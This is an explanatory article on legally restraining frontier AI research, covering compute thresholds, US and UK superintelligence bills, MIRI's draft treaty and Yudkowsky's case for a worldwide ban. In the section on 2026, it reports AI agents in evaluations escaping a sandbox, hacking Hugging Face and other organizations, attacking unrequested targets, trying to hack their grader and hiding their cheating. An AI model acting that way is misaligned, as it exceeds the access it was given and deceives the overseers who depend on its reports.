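# Restraining frontier AI research by law: legitimate state power, its limits and the tactics of its supporters

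## What it means to restrain AI research by law

Legal restraint of frontier AI research means using law to slow, limit or forbid work that would make frontier AI systems more capable. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program built for a single job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess, one frontier model can write software, answer legal questions and operate a computer on its own. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most AI law so far applies when a company sells a system or a customer uses one. Some lawmakers, researchers and company heads now want the law to cover the research itself as well.

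### Capability research and how the law measures it

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. It includes designing new models, looking for better training methods and carrying out the very large training runs that produce each new generation. Safety research aims, for example, to find out whether a model deceives its users or to make sure that it stops when told. The two often overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so lawmakers who want to restrain capability research but spare safety research have to decide how to classify work that is both.

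Statutes need something that an inspector can count. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures how fast a machine runs and has nothing to do with the size of the job.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

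C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the line of 10^25 above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. The line will catch many more models in time: Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 will exceed it by the end of 2028.

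Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but there are practical reasons to count the operations used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gives several: compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, is simple to quantify, can be known early in a model's life, and can be checked by outsiders. It is still only a proxy, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations, and developers can cheaply improve a finished model, for example by letting it work longer on each question. A legal definition can also draw on measured capability and the setting in which a company deploys the model, both of which the Institute for Law & AI discusses in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Some drafts also attach duties to the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial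 Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" alongside "frontier model" among the terms that the draft defines.

Laws can use the same compute threshold for very different purposes. The EU uses 10^25 operations to identify models for closer scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends using compute thresholds this way. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, work must stop temporarily at 10^25 operations. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains.

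### Limits on research, on release and on use

A limit on release applies when a developer gives others access to a system outside its custody. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, defines "deploy" in this way, according to the copy at congress.wiki. The definition covers releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Under it, a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff has not deployed the model.

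A limit on use allows a system to exist but restricts who may use it or for what purpose. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

A limit on research applies earlier than either. It forbids or delays the training run, or the use of an existing model to design the next one, whether or not anyone outside the company sees the result. Lawmakers can also restrict research indirectly by limiting the resources it needs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a separate Sanders bill of March 2026, would halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes safety and other laws, according to congress.wiki's summary.

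The distinction matters in practice because, before its release, a model can help build its successor or cause harm while its developer is still testing it. For this reason, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### The state, force and four questions

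In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a given territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits. For example, a security guard may eject a trespasser because the law allows it.

Every binding limit on research ultimately rests on that claim. If a company breaks a rule and ignores the fine, a court can order its bank to hand over the money. If the directors hide the money and carry on with the forbidden work, the police can come to the laboratory and use force if the directors resist. Few offenders would take things that far, and enforcement of the mildest rules rarely goes beyond a fine, but without such powers behind a rule, compliance would be voluntary.

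Weber called a state legitimate if its subjects obey it because they believe its rule is rightful, even if that rule is unjust. Many philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean a moral right to make a rule and enforce it, and the dispute over AI is about legitimacy in this sense.

A law that forbade any training run above 10^25 FLOP would raise four separate questions. The first is whether it is legal, which depends on the constitution and existing statutes. The second is whether it is legitimate. Someone might accept that Congress has the legal power to pass it and still deny that Congress has the right to imprison a scientist for running an experiment. The third is whether it is wise, which depends on how large the danger is, how valuable the research would have been and how rival countries would probably act. The fourth is whether anyone could enforce it, since a company or a foreign government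 might hide a training run.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The US Supreme Court upheld the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), but almost no one today thinks the federal government had a moral right to return people to slavery. National Prohibition rested on an amendment to the US Constitution and still did not stop Americans from drinking. Much of the argument about AI confuses these questions, as when one side says a ban would be justified and the other replies that it would not work.

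### From disclosure to treaty

Disclosure is the mildest instrument. The developer tells the government or the public what it has built, how it tested the system and what went wrong. In June 2026, an executive order by President Donald Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several proposals in Congress would make disclosure compulsory, at least for serious incidents. The natural sanction for failing to report or to submit to testing is a fine. S. 2938 sets one of at least $1 million for each day that a violation continues, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

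In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. The FRONTIER Act, proposed by one Democratic and one Republican member of the House, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Amodei favours closer supervision, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

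Licensing requires a company to get permission before it proceeds, whereas disclosure and audit rules let it proceed unless someone stops it. The Sanders-Casar bill would require any company that builds advanced AI to get a licence, called a "charter" in the bill, from a new federal department. Revoking a licence is itself a sanction, because the company then has to close the part of its business that needed it.

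A waiting period delays research for a fixed time. Amodei proposes that a company be required to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Such a rule still allows anyone to do the research once the wait is over.

A pause stops the work until stated conditions are met, while a ban lasts until lawmakers lift it. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause on advanced systems would begin at once and end when a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, whereas the prohibition of superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who violate the prohibition could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate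 death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders says he took the penalties from laws against the unlawful development of nuclear weapons.

Domestic law stops at the border, and states can use a treaty to extend restraints beyond it. According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanctions work differently between states because no world government holds Weber's monopoly on legitimate force. States can refuse to trade with an offender or withhold the advanced chips that training requires. Under Articles 41 and 42 of the United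 Nations Charter, the Security Council can order economic sanctions and, if it finds these inadequate, military action, though any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto either. Military force is the harshest of these sanctions and, like broad economic sanctions, can harm people who had no part in the research.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Calls to slow AI down are several years old, but part of what changed in 2026 was the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no human direction. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MeriTalk adds that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized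 access to the real systems of three organizations during evaluations, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he was alarmed that a swarm of agents attacked targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

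The companies also reported that AI was doing more of their research. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It said this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successors, in the full form without human involvement. "We are not there yet", the company wrote. Some critics doubted the warning, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Somewhat more independent evidence came in the autumn from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers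 attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued, but a leading developer had now said publicly that it needed more time and that voluntary steps by single companies would not be enough.

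In early December, government regulation still lagged behind AI development. The accord that the heads of six large technology companies had signed with Trump in September was voluntary. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts circulating in Congress but no consensus on which ideas should become law. It also cited a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

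### The main positions

Some supporters of legal restraint want states to ban superintelligence worldwide, because they think a system built in any one country could endanger people in all of them. Sanders and Casar would start with an American ban and a pause on advanced systems, then seek agreements with other countries. Irreplaceable, a campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants a halt to all frontier development so that Congress has time to write good law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a legal speed limit instead. This approach is often called "pacing", but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that no one yet knows what the word would mean in operation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter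 than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Trump prefers that the companies police themselves and resists anything that could hinder the industry, which he considers vital to competition with other countries.

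## The case for a ban enforced everywhere

The most far-reaching proposal for legal restraint comes from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has worked on this danger for more than twenty years. He wants an international law that stops AI from becoming more capable and binds governments and armies as well as companies in every country. He argues for it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he published in April after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house.

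### Why stopping part of the research would bring only delay

Engineers at AI companies write a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's aims off those numbers. Yudkowsky expects that controlling something far smarter than people would take a great deal of trial and error, as new engineering usually does, and that methods that worked on weaker systems would sometimes fail on stronger ones. With a superintelligence there might be no second try, because a hostile system could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. No one knows how much further capability can rise before that point, so he wants the legal limit set well below it.

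The next steps in the argument do not require his confidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. It points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Critics dispute that such estimates mean much, but the argument for a universal rule requires only that the risk be serious.

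Yudkowsky, who describes his general politics as close to libertarian, thinks that who should regulate a product depends on whom it can harm. If it endangers only willing customers, the matter is normally between them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so cities and countries can each try their own laws and people can choose where to live. A product that can kill people on the other side of the planet calls for a treaty. He puts superintelligence in this last group because even if it were legal to build one only in Iceland, a data centre there could still kill people in Texas. He raised this objection when supporters of a national halt to new data centres asked for his opinion, and they later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

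He then argues that AI progress does not depend on any single laboratory or person. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended all of its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips, because Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, cannot make enough to meet demand. And if one scientist stopped looking for the next advance, someone else would find one a few months later.

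From this he concludes that partial success is worth very little and that only a rule that applies everywhere can change the outcome. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler than it would have been, and twice the effort brings roughly twice the benefit. Stopping 5% of AI research, he argues, would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of the people a superintelligence would kill. The delay would be shorter than 5%, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it in parallel.

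The conclusion also depends on the time gained being too short to make the technology safe. Delay is worth having if safety researchers can use it, and Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more. If he is right, national limits fall far short. Someone who expects the problem to take five years could reasonably put a high value on a two-year delay.

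The case for a ban also depends on a bottleneck in the supply of chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A coalition of governments might be able to use that concentration to stop AI, though no private person could.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

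Yudkowsky acknowledges that such a law would rely on force. He starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that there is ultimately a gun behind every tax bill, which is Weber's point from the taxpayer's side. As a young reader, Yudkowsky took the remark to mean that all government is violence. He now thinks this reading misses a distinction most people rightly care about.

A well-run state uses force in ways people can predict and avoid, and it wants them to do so. The force comes from a few sources (for an American, the country, state, county and city) whose rules an ordinary person can learn. People who pay their taxes can be confident that tax collectors won't use force against them. A man with a firebomb is not one of these sources, and his victim could not have prevented the attack by following a rule. That is why people feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than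 by someone who calls for attacks in the street. Yudkowsky wants Altman, like everyone else, to be forbidden to build a superintelligence, liable to arrest if he tries, and otherwise safe. He also argues that unlawful violence would fail, since an attack on one company leaves the others running.

The distinction separates a ban from a firebombing, but it does not show that a ban would be legitimate. Yudkowsky himself says that predictable force can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. Supporters of a ban still have to show that a state may impose this particular rule, and their argument for that relies on the danger of frontier AI research.

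Yudkowsky uses the history of nuclear weapons to answer the common objection that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a ban. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Governments slowed its spread for decades without one, and hardly anyone has ever had to obey an order from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He argues that a law against smuggling chips and building secret data centres would add very little to the restrictions nearly everyone already lives under.

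The comparison supports his argument about liberty more than his argument about effectiveness. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has so far survived these failures. Scher and colleagues note the same four cases. They hold that a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard a ban that worked only as well as the nuclear treaty would have failed.

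### The 2023 article and the airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky first presented the proposal to a wide audience in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, which he thought was far too little. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold and lower the legal limit on training compute as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

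Opponents soon repeated this as a call for "bombing datacenters", and some as a call for "nuking" them. Yudkowsky calls both quotations fabricated. He had described states protecting an international ban after diplomacy failed, which is very different from a private person attacking a data centre in his own country while all other data centres keep running. He also says there is no reason to use nuclear weapons when a conventional missile would do, and that he considers the taboo against their first use one of the great achievements since 1945.

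He is right about the wording, and his whole argument rests on the difference between a state and a man with a truck bomb. But in the article he also asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Nuclear-armed allies, he wrote, should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He meant the risk that the other side would retaliate. A reader who thought AI much less dangerous than he did could quote him exactly and still find the proposal reckless. Yudkowsky also conceded to critics at the time that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that a threat to strike a non-member would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent.

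Yudkowsky mentions airstrikes partly because some treaties are never enforced, and he thinks this one must be. If he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have called him naive. His main reason, though, is deterrence. Wars can start because one government fails to see what will make another fight. He cites the view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings over Poland as a sign of weakness, and that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear weapons, stole enough chips for an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would want the United States and China to say plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept the risk.

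This applies the idea of predictable force to states. A government that knows exactly what would provoke force can avoid doing it. The reasoning holds only if the threat is believable. A government that doubted whether the United States and China feared AI more than nuclear retaliation might test them, however clearly they had stated the threat.

### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues turn the general idea into an illustrative treaty of fifteen articles, and call its numbers best guesses. The treaty is milder than the 1923-style disarmament of AI that the *TIME* article implied, because existing chips could keep running existing models under supervision.

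Supporters of a worldwide ban compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty. Under that treaty, which took effect in 1923, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

Article I forbids each member to build superintelligence or allow anything that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so members would presume that any unauthorized development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day.

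Article IV limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and approval by American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |

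The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. For runs in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

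The last column of the table explains Article V, which covers the chips. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

A run of 10^24 operations takes a hundred times as long as a run of 10^22 on the same hardware. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be registered within 120 days and kept in a declared facility, though its owner could keep it and use it remotely. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, and those with less would find a forbidden run impractically slow. Articles VI and VII extend supervision to newly made chips and to the use of registered ones. If inspectors could not tell what the registered chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

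These limits would not hold for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and anyone with sixteen chips could train it in a week without telling anybody. For this reason, their Article VIII restricts research itself, covering better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Under Article IX, each country would set penalties,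 and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they work. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate.

For those people, the ban would be much more than a small addition to the list of forbidden things. It would also be harder to predict than a training limit, which is a number that an engineer can check in advance. Whether a new method would "significantly increase model capabilities" is a matter of judgement, and in an emergency the technical body could move the boundary of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days before the Council had to approve the change. Researchers could ask for a ruling first, which helps, but the research rules still do worse than the training limits on Yudkowsky's own test.

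Articles X and XI cover whistleblower protection, inspections and dispute settlement. Article XII allows members to use sabotage, seizure and, as a last resort, military force to stop a project, even in a country that never joined. A member could act on its own assessment of the evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Articles XIII and XIV cover testing models and amending the treaty.

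Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for any of this, so they propose a gradual start. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, give notice of major training runs and test verification methods before bringing the full agreement into force. The search for chips would also proceed in stages, with monitoring of clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V.

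The draft is also out of date in a more serious way. In August 2025 it held that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, so it was enough to control training and let the models run. It warned that this would change once AI could do a substantial part of the research. By late 2026, judging by accounts from Anthropic and METR, AI was already contributing a good deal. A treaty signed now would probably have to supervise what people use existing models for, which the draft expected to be more invasive.

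They concede other drawbacks too. The world would forgo useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They respond to the worry about abuse by arguing that without a ban, one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its makers want. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects companies to build superintelligence and keep it under control, but it is less persuasive to those who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

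### When a ban could end

Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but this would not free it from the ban, because it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain subject to military action if it pursued superintelligence.

The conditions for lifting the restrictions appear only in the accompanying discussion. Scher and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), and that experts should agree the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Because none of these conditions is binding,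 the draft is a ban rather than a pause.

Treaties offer little guidance on how to do better. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None set out criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with how a dissatisfied country may leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

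Finke compares possible conditions for lifting the ban by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether they have precedents. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. It is also easy to check whether accidents have occurred, but accidents with today's systems are poor evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause some. Finke rates progress in safety and in society's readiness as the most accurate condition, though it is harder to verify than a date. These ratings are his own qualitative judgements.

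It is unclear whether MIRI's conditions could ever be met. Controls on misuse are the easiest to test, and even there the evidence is discouraging. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but after the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days. A global project is technically possible, but states would have to create a body that might become more powerful than they are.

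The alignment conditions face a deeper difficulty, because under the ban researchers could build a record only on systems that stay below the limit or on models that already exist. Yet a central reason for the ban is that methods which work on weaker systems may fail on a superintelligence. Anyone who holds that view firmly enough will never find the record sufficient. A mathematical proof that a system is safe would resolve this, but Finke notes that many AI developers treat such a proof as intractable. Alternatively, the global project could raise the limit in small steps and check the results each time. That could produce better evidence, though each step would carry some of the risk that the ban exists to prevent. People prepared to act without certainty would therefore have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and the treaty would have to specify who those people are.

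Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China, as a member of the Executive Council, could refuse to relax the limits because it thought them necessary, or because it was behind and wanted to stop its rival from pulling ahead. Finke instead proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draw up the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

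Governments would probably find Finke's proposal easier to sign, because no other country could make them give up the technology indefinitely. But a deadlock between Washington and Beijing, which would keep the ban in place under the MIRI draft, would instead let it expire, possibly decades before the safety work that Yudkowsky thinks necessary is done.

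## The bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

No country has signed a treaty of the kind that MIRI or Finke describes. During 2026, a few legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would ban superintelligence in their own countries and make a worldwide ban a foreign policy aim. None of the bills had become law by early December.

### The data centre bill of March 2026

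Sanders began with a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) describes it as the first bill of its kind. According to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers*, the laws Congress passed would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, protect workers from losing their jobs to it, and prevent data centres from pushing up electricity costs or harming nearby communities and the environment. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar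 jobs within one to five years.

A building site is much easier to inspect than a training method. But the bill would leave existing data centres running, and companies could keep training new models in them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a fixed stock of chips would still produce stronger models every year. The conditions for resuming construction also cover much more than dangerous research. A company could solve every safety problem and still be unable to build because Congress had not dealt with electricity prices. Only new legislation could end the moratorium, so it would be closer to a ban than a pause.

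The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. This addresses Yudkowsky's objection that a national halt would leave other countries free to build superintelligence. But hardly any country has such protections, so the clause would at first cut off most of the world, including American allies, and probably win customers for Chinese chipmakers.

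### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It applies to the research itself, and would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules.

The pause reportedly starts at 10^25 operations, though the sponsors' one-page summary gives no compute figure. Sixteen H100 chips would need about twenty years for a training run of that size, while ten thousand could finish it in about twelve days. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore not affect hobbyists or most university laboratories. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

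After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department, whose staff would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to resist shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

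The pause has no fixed length, so the president, who would nominate the head of the department, would have a good deal of power over how long it lasts. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. A president with that view could end the pause by appointing someone who quickly wrote weak rules. One who wanted to stop the industry altogether could leave the department half staffed so that the pause continued. Even a willing administration might take a long time to set up the department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department for AI would have to compete with the companies it regulated to hire many of its experts.

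The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. This provision could affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, which most people would call deceiving humans. Companies could keep their models while fixing such behaviour if the department treated it as a fault to repair, but if prosecutors treated it as a breach of the ban, much of the industry might already be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

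### Whether existing systems already qualify

Sanders and Casar narrowed their published definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their summary of 3 September covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains".

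The earlier wording would probably have covered systems that already existed. Superintelligence normally means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only equal human reasoning, but a ban on AI that can "match" humans covers both. A good frontier model can write working software, explain a contract and solve university mathematics problems, and few adults can do all three. A model of late 2026 would easily match an ordinary adult on "a broad range of tasks", but it might not match the best specialist in each field.

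The later wording has the same problem, because neither the summary nor the press release specifies which humans to compare with. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Law could be one domain or twenty, and a model might do very well in a written examination but badly at running a case for a year. Existing systems probably don't meet the later definition if the standard is a competent professional in most fields. Some evidence for this comes from AI research, where Anthropic still denied in June that AI could build its successors without people. But a prosecutor who compared the same models with the average adult could make a reasonable case that they met the definition.

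The September summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Otherwise, a company could stop just short of that level and let its customers make the final changes. But this provision makes a model's legality depend on what other people may discover. A model that is legal in March might become illegal in June because someone found a better way to connect several copies of it, even though its developer had changed nothing.

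The other half of the definition covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The earlier summary also included "undermining" the government, which could have covered a system that was just very good at propaganda. Dropping that word makes this half much narrower and closer to what the sponsors fear. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar definition, but it adds a presumption so that inspectors don't have to test whether a system meets it, which nobody could do safely. The sponsors' summaries include no such presumption.

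Vague wording does less harm in a law with milder consequences. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, would have officials assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains. A developer whose model was wrongly put in that group would face extra tests, while a similar mistake under the Sanders-Casar bill could send someone to prison.

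### Knowing in advance what is a crime

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal law is invalid if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for offenders with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then estimate how dangerous it was. A defendant could object on similar grounds to a law that required a jury to imagine whether a model could overthrow the government. But the Court added that laws may apply broad standards to what people actually do, so a ban based on measured performance would have a better chance of surviving.

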